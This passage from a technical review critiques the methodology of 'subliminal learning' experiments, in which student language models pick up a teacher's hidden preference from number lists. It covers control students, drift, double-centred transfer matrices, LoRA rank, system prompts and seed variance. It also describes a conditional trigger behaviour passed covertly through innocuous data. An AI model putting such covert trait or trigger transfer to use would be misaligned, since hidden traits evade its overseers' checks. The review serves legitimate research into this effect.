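The choice of animal also matters. The cat is one of the four animals for which the original study found transfer in Qwen. An experiment on one animal already known to work can show how strong the effect gets, but not how often it occurs. The LessWrong post warns that researchers may be tempted to concentrate on the traits that transferred and drop the rest, which gives a distorted picture. It recommends fixing a list of traits before the experiment and removing only those that fail to change the teacher's own behaviour.

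Li and colleagues also varied the teacher's task. Students of cat-loving teachers named the cat in 90.8% of answers after training on numbers, 63.1% after training on replies to strings of random words, and 34.3% after training on answers to medical questions, compared with about 3% for the base model. The control student was trained only on numbers, and nobody trained a student on the unmodified teacher's medical answers. The filter for the word replies and medical answers rejected only those containing "cat" or "cats", so a teacher told to fill its answers with love for cats could still have mentioned kittens, whiskers or purring. Some of the 63.1% and 34.3% may therefore be ordinary learning from visible hints, which would not count as subliminal.

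### Thousands of students and two kinds of control

Tang and colleagues used much smaller models, mainly 160-million-parameter versions of Pythia, which complete text and do not chat. They measured the probability of the target animal as the next word after phrases such as "My favorite animal is the".

Besides the matched control students, the experimenters prepared a control dataset of numbers that a computer drew uniformly from 0 to 999, without using a language model. A student trained on these numbers learns the format of the task but none of a language model's habits, such as writing 123 too often. If the two kinds of control student drift in the same way, the drift comes from the task itself, and if they drift differently, the difference comes from the kind of numbers a model tends to write.

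Tang and colleagues varied the training settings widely, which gave them thousands of students to compare. They counted the trait students that gave their target animal a higher probability than any control student did. To see how many would do so by chance, they shuffled the labels "trait" and "control" among the students 20,000 times and counted again each time. The table covers the number-sequence experiments with Pythia and with OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The third column gives the count that chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time.

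| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Chance level | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 5,806 (97% of runs) | 258 | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 5,010 (19%) | 586 | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 907 (86%) | 62 | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 767 (37%) | 101 | 2.5 points |

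Nearly all same-model Pythia students beat every control student, which is a demanding test. All four conditions gave the same p-value, the smallest that 20,000 shuffles can produce, so the shuffle test shows that some transfer exists but does not distinguish a strong effect from a weak one. The median gain counts only students that beat the controls, so it overstates a typical student's gain. For Pythia models with different starting weights and data order, the median was under one point even without the students that failed to beat the controls.

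Tang and colleagues gave the teachers in these experiments a favourite animal by fine-tuning them on 50 short sentences, but they generated the control numbers with the original model. Fine-tuning could worsen a teacher's predictions of ordinary text by up to three nats per token, at which point the teacher gave the correct next token about a twentieth of its former probability. The teachers of the trait and control students therefore still differed in how well they predicted text, as well as in their favourite animal. Damage to the teacher would not obviously make a student fond of dogs in particular, and the gains were concentrated on the target animal. But a placebo teacher, like the one Tang and colleagues used in their other experiments, would have removed the doubt.

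### What one matched control leaves open

A control student can't show whether the effect is specific to the trait that the teacher's prompt named. The statistical model in the LessWrong post makes this gap precise. Train one student for each of several traits and test every student on every trait. Let y_ij be the rise in trait j, over the base model, in the student whose teacher had trait i. The model is

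y_ij = μ + r_i + c_j + γd_ij + noise.

Here μ is the average rise across all students and traits, r_i is how far student i scores above average across all traits, and c_j is how far trait j rises in every student. The indicator d_ij is 1 when the student is tested on its own teacher's trait and 0 otherwise, so γ measures the extra rise specific to the teacher's trait.

Now add a control student with its own general level r_0, and assume that it shares the trait effects c_j. Its score on trait j is μ + r_0 + c_j, apart from noise. Subtracting this from the score of the student with trait j leaves

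r_j − r_0 + γ.

Comparing with the control removes c_j, the drift towards one particular animal. But γ is still mixed with r_j − r_0, the difference in how much the two students rise on all animals. An owl student that names all animals more often than the control student, perhaps because it refuses fewer questions, would show a positive difference even if γ were zero.

The mixture can also hide a real effect, which is relevant to the elephant, dog and tiger in Qwen. Suppose, with invented figures, that the control student names the elephant in 12% of its answers, students of the other nine animals in 4%, and the elephant student in 8%. The elephant student's log-odds ratio is −0.45 against the control but 0.74 against the students of other animals. In this example, a prompt about loving any animal makes students name the elephant less often, and the elephant prompt partly offsets that drop.

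Van der Weijden and colleagues left out this comparison because of the near-zero bars in the original figure, but it is still useful. If students of other animals hardly ever name the elephant while the control student often does, this comparison is the most likely to reverse the sign. It would need no further training. Each animal student answered the same 50 questions, so the answers of the nine other groups can be used to calculate the elephant, dog and tiger rates.

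A single control student can also distort the comparison if it has quirks of its own. Zhao and Zhong trained 100 students of teachers that loved two colours at once, such as blue and indigo, and measured all of them against one control student. The control's teacher was also prompted to love two colours, but the prompt did not name them. Both colours gained more than they did in the control in 39 students, only one did in 40, and neither did in 21, so 82 of the 200 named colours ended up below the control. Some of these preferences may have failed to transfer, but the control's prompt may also have contributed, since enthusiasm for unnamed colours could raise the probability of all colours. If the control student also happened to have a high probability for "blue", the preference of every student of a blue-loving teacher would look weaker than it was. Training several control students on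 separate datasets would show how much of the pattern depends on the one they used.

The result is also specific to the setting in which both students were tested. Nief and colleagues found that the effect weakens or disappears when the system prompt at test time differs from the one used in training. Comparison with an otherwise identical control student can't reveal this dependence, because both students are tested under the same prompt.

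Finally, comparison with a control trained on neutral numbers can't distinguish a liking from familiarity. A teacher that loves cats and one that hates them both have cats in their prompts, but the unmodified teacher does not. Amjith and colleagues found that students of both teachers named the cat as an animal they love almost equally often, and far more often than the original model did.

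## Students of teachers with other traits or the opposite attitude

Comparing a student with a control student does not show whether a gain is specific to the teacher's trait. It also does not show whether the student of an owl-loving teacher has come to like owls or only mentions them more often. To find out, experimenters compare students of different teachers with one another. Some experiments change what the teacher loves, and others keep the subject the same and change the teacher's attitude to it.

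### Thirty teachers by thirty answers

Zhao and Zhong chose 30 traits of one kind, such as colours, and trained one student for each. They scored every student on all 30 answers and put the gains in a table, which they call the trait-transfer matrix. Each row is a teacher's trait z, each column is an answer z′, and the cell SL(z, z′) is the answer's log-probability gain over the base model, averaged over the questions. The 30 diagonal cells hold the same-trait gains that most studies report. The other 870 cells hold cross-trait gains, such as the emerald student's gain on "green". The matrix need not be symmetric, since an emerald student can move towards green without a green student moving towards emerald.

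Zhao and Zhong built 30 of these tables from 900 students. With Qwen2.5-7B, they covered cities, animals and colours under six training conditions each. In three conditions, the student trained on text from the teacher (number lists, solutions to school maths problems or Python code). In the other three, it learned to match the teacher's probabilities over 100 two-digit numbers, random tokens or chemical symbols. Four more models (Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B) trained only on number lists. Each student was trained with a single seed.

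### Removing what all the students share

The diagonal of a trait-transfer matrix can mislead, as a small table with invented gains shows.

| Teacher's animal | Gain on "cat" | Gain on "dog" | Gain on "owl" | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Owl | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Column mean | 4/3 | −2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 |

The dog teacher's student has as large an advantage for its own animal as the cat and owl students have for theirs, even though its same-trait gain is 0 and theirs are 2. "Dog" stayed level in that student but lost a nat in the other two, so the gain of 0 doesn't show that the love of dogs failed to pass on.

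Double-centring makes this visible. It subtracts from each cell the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adds the mean of the whole table:

centred(z, z′) = SL(z, z′) − row mean − column mean + grand mean.

The last term adds back the overall average, because subtracting both the row mean and the column mean removes it twice. The cat cell becomes 2 − 2/3 − 4/3 + 2/3 = 2/3, and the dog cell becomes 0 − 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 2/3. The owl cell is also 2/3, and all six off-diagonal cells become −1/3.

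A row mean measures one student's average gain across all the answers. A column mean measures drift shared by the students of all teachers, here a fall for "dog" and a rise for "cat" and "owl". Centring leaves the part of each gain that neither mean explains. In the statistical model from the LessWrong post, the specific effect γ is the gap between diagonal and off-diagonal cells, which here is 2/3 − (−1/3) = 1 nat. The centred diagonal shows only 2/3 because each student's own gain also enters the means. If that model holds, centring a table of n traits multiplies the effect by 1 − 1/n, so with 30 traits the loss is about 3%.

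The column means are not enough to tell where the shared drift comes from. If a control student had moved by 1, −1 and 1, the whole drift would be due to the number task. If it hadn't moved at all, the drift would be due to something all the animal prompts have in common. The centred table is the same in both cases. It also doesn't depend on whether gains are measured from the base model or from a single control student, because changing the reference shifts every entry in a column by the same amount, which centring removes. Zhao and Zhong point out this cancellation for the base model and note that it does not hold for rankings of uncentred gains.

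### How large the shared part is

"Blue" gives the clearest case of shared drift. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, gives it 88.5% of the total probability of the 30 colours. After 43 of the 471 weight updates, its average log-probability had fallen below the base model's in 29 of the 30 colour students, all but the student of the yellow-loving teacher, while most other colours had gained. Blue had fallen even in the student of the blue-loving teacher, so a same-trait test at that point would have suggested that a blue-loving teacher makes its student like blue less.

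A general shift towards lower-case replies can't be the whole explanation, since it would have raised "blue" too. The pattern looks more like a weakening of the model's usual favourite, but the table has no control student, so it can't show whether training on numbers alone would have caused this.

Zhao and Zhong also measure how many distinct patterns the whole table contains. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each of which is one profile of gains across the 30 answers, multiplied by a different strength for each teacher. If e_i is the share of the table's squared size that pattern i accounts for, the effective rank is

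exp(−Σ e_i ln e_i).

The effective rank equals 1 when one pattern accounts for everything and k when k patterns contribute equally. For the uncentred colour table, it was 1.09 after 43 updates, so one pattern made up at least 98% of the squared gains. The students had moved by different amounts but in nearly the same direction, regardless of their teachers' favourite colour. By the end of training, the effective rank was 4.74. Teacher-specific effects emerged late, so a short run is especially likely to show mostly drift.

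Pick rates can also drift a lot. Blank and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers from animal-loving OLMo teachers. They found no transfer between the two models, so these students show how number training changes a preference when the trait does not transfer. The dog teacher's student named dogs in 5.2% of its answers, compared with 10.1% for the base model. For tigers, the rate fell from 8.4% to 2.6%. With Qwen teachers and OLMo students, the tiger rate fell from 11.3% to 6.2%, while the dog rate rose slightly, from 11.9% to 13.2%. Numbers from a different model may cause more drift than a student's own, because the argument that the weight updates average to zero holds only for text the student could have written itself.

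Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, built their whole experiment on a table of two teachers and two answers, the smallest that allows centring. Their students train on their own text and never see a teacher's. For each request, a student writes eight lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge scores each list by the probability it gives that list. The judge is the student's own base model with a trait, for example a prompt to love elephants. Training then makes the better-scoring lists more likely.

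Each run has a twin with the same starting weights and requests, whose judge prefers a different animal, say the tiger. The experimenters track the margin B, which is the log-probability of "elephant" minus that of "tiger" on 40 questions. The transfer is

S = ½(change in B under the elephant judge − change in B under the tiger judge).

If B rises by 0.50 in one run and 0.43 in the other, the shared 0.43 cancels and S is 0.035. In the two-by-two table of gains, S equals the specific effect γ.

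Without the twin runs, drift would have hidden the effect, because its standard deviation was 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of the trait signal. In most settings the twins moved in the same direction and differed only in how far they moved. Kim and Choi established transfer in 18 of 46 usable combinations of model, judge, task and animal pair, always towards the judge's animal. The effects are small. An S of 0.035, which they give for scale, changes the elephant-to-tiger ratio by about 7% between twins. Students trained by reinforcement learning on a judge's scores may also drift differently from students trained on a teacher's numbers, so the ratio of drift to signal may not be the same in the standard experiment.

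### Rivals that gain more than the teacher's trait

In the uncentred tables of Zhao and Zhong, another trait gained more than the teacher's own in 678 of 900 cases, or 75.3%. This happened in 235 of 300 cases for cities, 241 for animals and 202 for colours. In 508 of the 678 cases, at least one of the traits that gained more came from the same group as the teacher's trait, such as colours of a similar hue. Many of these leads were large, with 418 traits ahead by more than a nat.

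The teacher's trait came first among 30 answers in 222 of 900 cases, which suggests some transfer. If the trait had no influence, it would come first in about 30 cases. The cases share models and traits, so they aren't 900 independent trials, but a count seven times that baseline is hard to put down to chance.

Some of the 678 must also reflect drift. In the invented table, the dog teacher's student gained more on "cat" and "owl" than on "dog", even though the teacher's love of dogs had passed on as strongly as the other teachers' preferences. Among the 30 students of Amjith and colleagues, a rival led in 25 cases when the reference was the base model and in 13 when it was the other students. If the same pattern holds in Zhao and Zhong's tables, drift accounts for a good part of the 678, but many real rivals would remain.

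The choice between gains and final probabilities matters less here. In the three sets of Qwen students trained on number lists, a rival trait gained more probability than the teacher's trait in 64 of 90 cases, and a rival had a higher final probability in 72.

Zhao and Zhong tracked the probabilities of four words for red during the training of a student whose teacher loved vermilion. In the first 50 updates, "red", "crimson", "scarlet" and "vermilion" gained about equally. Then "red" and "scarlet" moved ahead of the other two. By the end of training, "red" had gained 10.89 nats over a control student, making it more than 50,000 times as probable. "Scarlet" had gained 6.21 nats and "vermilion" 0.16, a 17% rise in probability.

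Red gained the most, but the most likely answer from the vermilion-loving teacher's student was scarlet, with 83% of the probability among the 30 colours. Red had 17% and vermilion 0.0014%. Scarlet was also the most likely answer from the scarlet-loving teacher's student. Someone who asked both students for their favourite colour would mostly hear "scarlet" and could not tell which one had the vermilion-loving teacher. A study that scored only the teacher's own trait would record one success and one failure, although both students had clearly moved towards the reds. Vermilion may have stayed low because it is a rare word that models seldom give as a favourite, so a general push towards reds mostly raises the probability of more common names.

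### Related traits rise together

To test for such groupings across all 30 tables, Zhao and Zhong divided the cities into six groups by region, the animals into six by kind and habitat, and the colours into six by hue. They centred each table, left out the diagonal, and compared the average gain between traits in the same group with the average between traits in different groups. The table gives five of their results, in nats.

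| Model and training data | Traits | Same group | Different groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, number probabilities | Cities | 4.71 | −1.13 | 5.84 |
| Qwen2.5, Python code | Colours | 1.33 | −0.40 | 1.73 |
| Qwen2.5, maths solutions | Animals | 0.88 | −0.21 | 1.09 |
| Llama 3.1, number lists | Cities | 0.52 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Mistral, number lists | Colours | 0.44 | −0.12 | 0.56 |

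The difference was positive in all 30 conditions and ranged from 0.031 nats, a difference in probability of about 3%, to 5.84 nats. To check whether arbitrary groups would produce differences as large, Zhao and Zhong randomly reassigned the traits to groups of the same sizes, 100,000 times per table. Every p-value was below 0.013 after Holm's correction, which makes each test stricter to account for the other 29.

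The shuffling test shows that the grouping fits these students, but not that a fresh set would reproduce it, since each of these students had one training seed. The hue groups also started as a way to arrange a figure, so the colour result is exploratory.

For the five models trained on number lists, the median correlation between their tables of group averages was 0.72 for cities, 0.46 for animals and 0.59 for colours. For individual pairs of traits, the correlations were only 0.32, 0.13 and 0.30. If a love of one city spreads to others in the region among one model's students, that is a fair guide to what will happen with a different model, but which neighbouring city gained most is a poor guide.

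*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) gives reason to expect less order than this. Hadley and Gultepe argue that the link between a prompt and the numbers it favours is an accident of the model's weights, so prompts about lions and tigers need not produce similar lists. To support this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The preference shifts became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas the noise should have destroyed the link if it depended on meaning.

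The noise experiment is relevant to the origin of the link, but it doesn't compare lion lists with tiger lists. Zhao and Zhong made a comparison of that kind. They measured how each teacher's prompt changed the probabilities of 100 two-digit numbers, and how similar these changes were between teachers. More similar changes went with stronger transfer, with a correlation of 0.63 for colours and 0.36 for cities and for animals. These figures include each teacher's comparison with itself, which raises the correlations because the similarity is always perfect. Without these self-comparisons, the colour correlation was 0.50.

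The association between owls and a certain number may be meaningless, but a prompt about hawks may still put the model in a similar state and so produce many of the same associations. The evidence counts against the stronger idea that the model handles related prompts so differently that their data have nothing in common.

### Which gains start from the base model and which from a control

Zhao and Zhong's paper uses more than one reference, so its gains are not all comparable with each other.

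| Result | Reference |
|---|---|
| Fall of "blue", effective rank, 678 of 900 cases | Base model |
| Clusters of related traits | The other students, because double-centring cancels the base model |
| Gains of the vermilion teacher's student | Control student |
| Students of teachers that love two named colours | Control student whose teacher loves two unnamed colours |

A control student is not automatically a safer comparison. In a small side experiment, teachers were prompted to love three or four named colours, and each control student's teacher was prompted to love the same number of unnamed ones. The two control teachers' prompts differed only in the number of colours, but the four-colour control student gave "red" a log-probability 2.5 nats higher than the three-colour one did, making that answer about 12 times as likely.

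That difference was enough to reverse one result. When vermilion was added to red, scarlet and crimson in the teacher's prompt, the log-probability of "red" in the student rose by 1.5 nats, but the gain over the control fell by 1.0 because the control had risen further. When vermilion was added to red, cerulean and azure, "red" rose by 4.6 nats, or 2.1 after subtracting the control's rise. The change in wording may have had a systematic effect, or one of the two control students may have been unusual. One training seed each is not enough to tell which, and either way a gain of two or three nats over a single control looks less reliable.

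The two-colour experiment also suggests that clusters of related colours gain and lose together. Of its 100 pairs of colours, 50 were "aligned", meaning that the two colour prompts changed the model's internal state in similar ways, and 50 were "opposed". Both colours ended on the same side of the control in 39 of the aligned pairs but only 21 of the opposed ones. Some of this agreement may come from comparing both colours with the same control student. If that student's preference for blues were unusually high or low, both colours in any pair of blues would shift the same way, a problem that double-centred tables don't have.

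### Teachers that love, think about or hate the trait

All the teachers so far were told to love something, but Amjith and colleagues varied the attitude. Their prompt for the hating teacher keeps the usual template but replaces "favorite" with "least favorite" and "love" with "hate" ("hatred" in the last sentence). In a third version, they told the teacher only that it thinks about owls all the time and should fill its answers with them. The students were copies of Qwen3-VL-8B.

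To measure attitudes toward cats, the experimenters sampled 250 answers from each student to questions such as "What animal do you love?" and to matching questions about the animal it hates. The table gives the share of answers that name a cat.

| Model | As an animal it loves | As an animal it hates |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8% | 0% |
| Students of the cat-loving teacher | 42% | 0% |
| Students of the cat-hating teacher | 39% | 20% |

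Professed love of cats rose 34 points over the original model, and 31 of those points also appeared when the teacher's attitude was reversed. Some of the 31 may be baseline drift, but the table has no student of an unmodified teacher to check this against.

The 20% in the last row is an average over three students with very different results. One named the cat in 60% of its answers about hated animals, and the other two did so in less than 1%. Only the first student gave any sign of having learned its teacher's attitude, although all three had trained on data from the same kind of teacher. With different students, the average could easily have been 0% or 40%.

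For owls and crimson, unlike cats, the students' answers depended almost entirely on the teacher's attitude. Students of the owl-loving teacher named the owl as their favourite in 9% of answers, and students of the owl-hating teacher never did. For crimson the rates were 65% and 3%. The cat questions asked about love, while the owl and crimson questions asked about favourites. This wording does not explain the contrast with cats, which persisted when Amjith and colleagues swapped the two sets of questions.

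On the favourite questions, the hating teachers' students gave "owl" or "crimson" a log-probability 1.6 to 3.7 nats above the base model's, which makes the answer 5 to 40 times as likely. An answer that starts out rare enough can become that much more likely and still not appear in a sample, so a rate of zero doesn't rule out an effect. But these gains are measured against the base model, and Zhao and Zhong's colour tables show that most colours become more likely early in training whatever the teacher loves. Two of their control students differed by 2.5 nats on a single colour. A gain near 1.6 nats is therefore weak evidence of a trait unless students of unmodified teachers gain much less.

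### A preference or only a concept

If a student learns a preference, it should become more likely to answer "owl" when asked what it loves and less likely when asked what it hates. If it learns only the concept, "owl" should become more likely in both cases. The evidence suggests that students learn only the concept, because on questions about hated things, every owl and crimson student gave its trait a higher log-probability than the base model did, including the students of loving teachers.

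The same pattern appears in generated pictures. The image generator Qwen-Image uses the same language model to read its prompts, so Amjith and colleagues could replace that model with a student and examine the resulting pictures. With students of the cat-loving teacher, the share of cat pictures rose by 16.5 percentage points for prompts like "An animal I love." and by 25.2 points for prompts like "The animal I hate the most." A student that had learned to love cats should not add more of them to pictures of hated animals. With students of the cat-hating teacher, the effect was similar but weaker, with increases of 7.8 and 15.1 points.

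Kim and Choi found that a judge with an animal prompt tends to prefer larger or smaller numbers, depending on the animal. This preference mostly remained when they changed "You love" to "You hate", so the bias comes largely from the animal's name being in the prompt. They also tried pairs of prompts that contain the same words and differ only in which animal gets which attitude, such as "You like sloths. You dislike lemurs." and "You dislike sloths. You like lemurs." The difference between the judges' scores shrank to a fifth or less of what single-animal prompts produced. This is the most tightly controlled test, because both judges' prompts mention the same concepts, and it leaves little signal that could come from the attitude.

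The attitude still made some difference. Kim and Choi retrained six settings with reworded prompts, and transfer appeared in five with "love", three with "hate" and two with a neutral mention. The models were small and the effects faint, so transfer may have gone undetected in some settings. The ranking of the three prompts still agrees with the owl and crimson results. A loving prompt seems to be the most effective, but a hating prompt can also produce transfer.

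Mentioning the animal often in the training text is also not enough. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that*, used GPT-4.1 nano and had teachers paraphrase 1,000 hostile sentences about dolphins, such as one calling a dolphin's appearance bloated and displeasing. After training on a neutral teacher's paraphrases, students named the dolphin in 34.4% of answers, hardly more than the original model's 31.8%. When the teacher's prompt told it to love dolphins, the students' rate was 18.1 points higher than with the neutral teacher. The same experiment with eagles gave a difference of 12.8 points. A second model checked the paraphrases and found that fewer than 0.5% softened or reversed the hostile meaning.

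A love of dolphins survived many insults to them, but this doesn't show that the students learned a preference rather than only the concept. The neutral teacher's students are not a fair test of the concept, because they see the hostile sentence as part of the request. The request already explains why the reply is about dolphins, so the students can fit the reply without a change to their weights. The system prompt is the only influence that the students never see, and it used the word "love" in every trait condition, so Gisler and colleagues can't separate the attitude from the concept. A teacher told to hate dolphins and given the same sentences would have separated the two.

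In some setups, students acquire more than a concept. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise, then trained a student on the teacher's number lists. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none of those with men's names or no name. General familiarity with French or with names would not produce that pattern, because the student also had to learn when to use French. It also answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with women's names that had not appeared in the teacher's training.

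Two differences from the animal experiments may explain why so much of the behaviour transferred. The teacher had the behaviour in its weights instead of in a prompt, and the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 likeliest next tokens, which hold far more information than one sampled number. Amjith and colleagues suggest that the teacher's attitude might also transfer if students trained on probabilities.

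There is also evidence that the attitude reaches students trained only on sampled numbers, but does not always show in their answers. Amjith and colleagues compared their students' weight changes with the model's internal representations of English words. The best match was "disgusting" for all 19 students of hating teachers, but for none of the 30 students of loving teachers or of ten students of an unmodified teacher. The 19 included the cat students, which had named cats as animals they love in 39% of their answers.

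## Changing the training settings and the system prompt

Most of the experiments so far used one LoRA rank, one learning rate and one system prompt for all students. Nief and colleagues varied these settings in about 10,000 runs, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B. Their basic recipe resembles that of van der Weijden and colleagues. Unless they state otherwise, each result is an average over six datasets that the teacher wrote with different dataset seeds.

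### LoRA rank

Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students for 16 animals at a range of LoRA ranks and with full fine-tuning. Where a preference transferred, the pick rate usually rose with rank, peaked and then fell, a pattern they call an inverted U. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. Students trained for a favourite tree or band gave noisier results but mostly followed the same curve. Gemma students picked up preferences too, while Llama 3.1 8B showed almost no transfer.

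In the main figure, the cat preference was strongest at rank 8, while the eagle, owl and wolf preferences were strongest at rank 64. Dolphin students showed no effect at any rank. The table gives pick rates, in percent, for four of the animals when Qwen students were trained and answered under the model's default system prompt.

| LoRA rank | Cat | Eagle | Owl | Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.5 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 8.9 |
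| 1 | 15.4 | 10.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 10.7 | 16.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 39.0 | 22.8 | 10.9 | 20.8 |
| 32 | 12.3 | 21.1 | 16.1 | 50.4 |
| 64 | 10.6 | 35.3 | 21.4 | 46.3 |
| 128 | 1.4 | 71.9 | 13.5 | 37.1 |
| 512 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 10.3 |

In this table the eagle's rate peaks at rank 128, where it is twice the rate at rank 64, and the wolf's rate peaks at rank 32. The paper therefore reports two different best ranks for each of these animals, so six datasets may not be enough to locate a peak.

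Some students named their teacher's favorite animal far less often than the base model did. At rank 128, students of cat-loving teachers named the cat in 1.4% of their answers, compared with 9.5% for the base model. At rank 2, students of wolf-loving teachers named the wolf in 1.0%, compared with 8.9%. Either the number task itself lowered these rates by about eight points, or the base model answered under different conditions from the students. Nief and colleagues compare their students only with the base model and describe no control student, so we can't tell which from their results.

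The answer affects the shape of the curve. Wolf students at rank 4 scored 9.1%, which looks like no transfer compared with 8.9%. But if a control student would have scored 1%, as the rank-2 student did, 9.1% would correspond to a log-odds ratio of 2.3, about as large as the owl effect at rank 8. The falling side of the cat's curve has the same problem, because the drop from 39.0% to 1.4% combines the loss of transfer with whatever pushed the rate below 9.5%.

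### A baseline for each system prompt

Qwen's default system prompt describes the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant made by Alibaba Cloud. Nief and colleagues also used a version that names ChatGPT and OpenAI instead, and an empty prompt. They trained students under each of the three and tested every student under all three.

Wolf students trained under the Qwen prompt reached 50.4% when they also answered under it. When they answered under the ChatGPT prompt, they scored between 15.5% and 19.9% at every rank from 2 to 256.

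Those scores are about twice the base model's 8.9%. The ChatGPT prompt probably raises the wolf's baseline whatever the student has learned, so the increase is weak evidence that transfer survived the change of prompt. The scores hardly vary with rank, unlike those under the Qwen prompt, and students trained under the empty prompt also scored between 15.5% and 19.1% when they answered under the ChatGPT prompt. The higher baseline is an inference, since Nief and colleagues give one base-model rate per animal, not one per prompt.

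We can make the same inference for the other animals. The next table gives the lowest and highest pick rates across ranks 2 to 256, only for students that answered under a different prompt from the one they trained with.

| Animal | Base model | Tested under Qwen prompt | Tested under empty prompt | Tested under ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 0.3–4.4% | 2.1–3.4% | 0.9–1.3% |
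| Eagle | 4.7% | 4.6–12.8% | 7.8–8.9% | 9.8–12.5% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.9–3.9% | 0.9–1.2% | 1.4–2.1% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 0.3–2.6% | 10.7–13.3% | 15.5–19.9% |

In the last two columns, neither the rank nor the training prompt makes much difference. An eagle student that scores 12% under the ChatGPT prompt has probably gained nothing, even though 12% is well above the published base rate.

For cats and wolves, no student in the Qwen column comes close to the base model's rate. Training on numbers may make Qwen name both animals less often under its default prompt, even when the student trained under a different prompt, or the published base rates may be too high for this comparison. Other studies support the second explanation for cats, since Blank and colleagues measured a base rate of 2.0% in the same model and Li and colleagues measured 3.1%. If the correct base rate for cats is about 2%, the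 1.4% at rank 128 is an ordinary failure to transfer, and the gain at rank 8 is 37 points instead of 29.5.

The highest rate in these experiments has a similar weakness. Wolf students that both trained and answered under the ChatGPT prompt reached 97.9% at rank 8, but the prompt had no similar effect for the other three animals. Eagle students scored between 3.2% and 7.1% at ranks 2 to 64, roughly half the rate of the mismatched eagle students under the same test prompt. Cat and owl students mostly scored at or below the mismatched students.

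This pattern would appear if every student trained under the ChatGPT prompt had drifted towards preferring wolves, whatever animal its teacher loved. It would also appear if only the wolf preference transferred and the other students drifted somewhere else. Counting how often the cat, eagle and owl students answered "wolf" would show which explanation is right.

Other changes to the prompt had large and inconsistent effects. When it named Claude and Anthropic instead of Qwen and its maker, wolf students' scores rose from 22.0% to 75.8% at rank 16, and owl students' scores rose from 21.4% to 41.9% at rank 64, but cat students never exceeded 2.6%. Nief and colleagues say that a prompt of meaningless sentences tends to give weak transfer, but their own figures for eagles and owls don't fit this. Eagle students scored 46.2% with the meaningless prompt at rank 32, compared with 21.1% under the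 Qwen prompt, and owl students scored 8.9% at rank 1, compared with 0.6%.

The position of the prompt also matters. At rank 1, owl students that trained and answered under the Qwen system prompt named the owl in 0.6% of answers. When the experimenters moved the same text into the user's message at test time, the rate was 33.7%. Without the base model's rate for that format, it isn't clear how much of the 33.7% is transfer. But anyone who had tested only the usual format would have concluded that the owl preference doesn't transfer at rank 1.

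### The draw of the dataset

To see how much an error bar depends on the dataset seed, which mattered far more than the training seed for Nief and colleagues, suppose that an experimenter draws k datasets and trains m students on each. If pick rates vary with a standard deviation of σ_D between datasets and σ_T between students of one dataset, the variance of the overall average is

σ_D²/k + σ_T²/(km).

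If σ_D were 15 points and σ_T were 5, for example, the average of five students trained on one dataset would have a standard error of about 15 points, because the dataset's variance of 225 doesn't shrink however many students train on it. Five students with a dataset each would give a standard error of about 7 points for the same amount of training. An experimenter with one dataset would see only the small differences between its five students, and would report a standard error of about 2 points.

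Actual variation between runs can be at least this large. Blank and colleagues trained Qwen students on a cat-loving teacher's numbers with six seeds and found an average pick rate of 67.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 49.0% to 86.4%, which implies a standard deviation of about 18 points between runs. Sampling 5,000 answers from one student would give a margin of error of only 1.3 points. Single runs can easily differ by 20 points, so variation between runs could explain a difference of that size between two studies, or between two neighbouring ranks with one run each.

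In Morgulis and Hewitt's experiments, a topic could transfer strongly with one seed and hardly at all with another, but no seed was consistently better across topics. A seed that works well for the cat may therefore not work for the owl.

The effect of the teacher's sampling temperature also depends on the animal. Nief and colleagues found that cat preferences transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most likely next token, while eagle preferences transferred best at higher temperatures. They suggest that sampling without randomness is most reliable when the teacher strongly favours one digit, but that when its probability is spread over several digits, its outputs reflect that spread only if sampling is random.

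### One learning rate for every rank

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, based on the inverted U and the failure of full fine-tuning. Their sweep used a learning rate of 0.0002 for every rank and set α equal to r, so the factor α/r in the LoRA formula was always 1. The product BA is a sum of r pieces, each a column of B times a row of A. A higher rank adds more pieces, so a single update at the same learning rate can probably move the weights further. If so, training at this rate is gentle at rank 2 and much rougher at rank 256.

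Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tested whether this shared learning rate produced the inverted U. They trained cat students in Qwen on 10,000 lists with the learning rate of Nief and colleagues and got the same curve. When they instead tried several learning rates at each rank and kept the one that gave the strongest preference, the inverted U disappeared, and transfer fell steadily as the rank increased.

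They repeated the tuned sweep with 25,800 lists for the cat, owl, dog and dolphin. Transfer fell as rank increased for all four, including the dolphin, for which Nief and colleagues had found no effect at any rank. The cat student named the cat in 87% of its answers at rank 1 and in 3% after full fine-tuning.

For the animal experiments, Feng and colleagues compare students with the untrained model, and they describe control students only for a separate letter-counting experiment. Drift is still unlikely to explain their largest effects, because drift from the number task would push owl and cat students in the same direction. With 250,000 lists, owl students named the owl in 92–100% of answers at ranks from 2 to 256, while cat students moved just as clearly towards the cat.

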